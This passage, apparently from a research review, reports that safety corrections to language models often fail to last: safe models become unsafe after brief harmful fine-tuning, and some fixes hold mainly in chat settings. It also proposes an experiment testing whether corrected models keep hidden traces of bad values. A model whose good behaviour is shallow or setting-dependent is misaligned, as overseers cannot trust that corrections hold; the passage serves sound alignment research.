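Fewer corrections last through further training or carry over to new settings. Ji and colleagues' safe models became unsafe again after a little bad training. Training on chemistry weakened the values of Minder and colleagues' models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' fixes worked mainly in chat. Good values were about as fragile as bad ones in these experiments, which suggests that the difficulty is making any late training last.

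No study here tested whether a corrected model would relearn a bad value faster than a model that never had it. Ji and colleagues came closest, but all the models they compared had been through the same kind of pretraining, so none could stand in for a model that never had the value. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a first test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could take two of the post-trained models, one that had seen bad examples and one that had seen as little text about AI as possible, and train both on the same new stories of misbehaving AI. If the first changed much faster, it would have kept a trace of what it learned earlier, despite behaving well after post-training.
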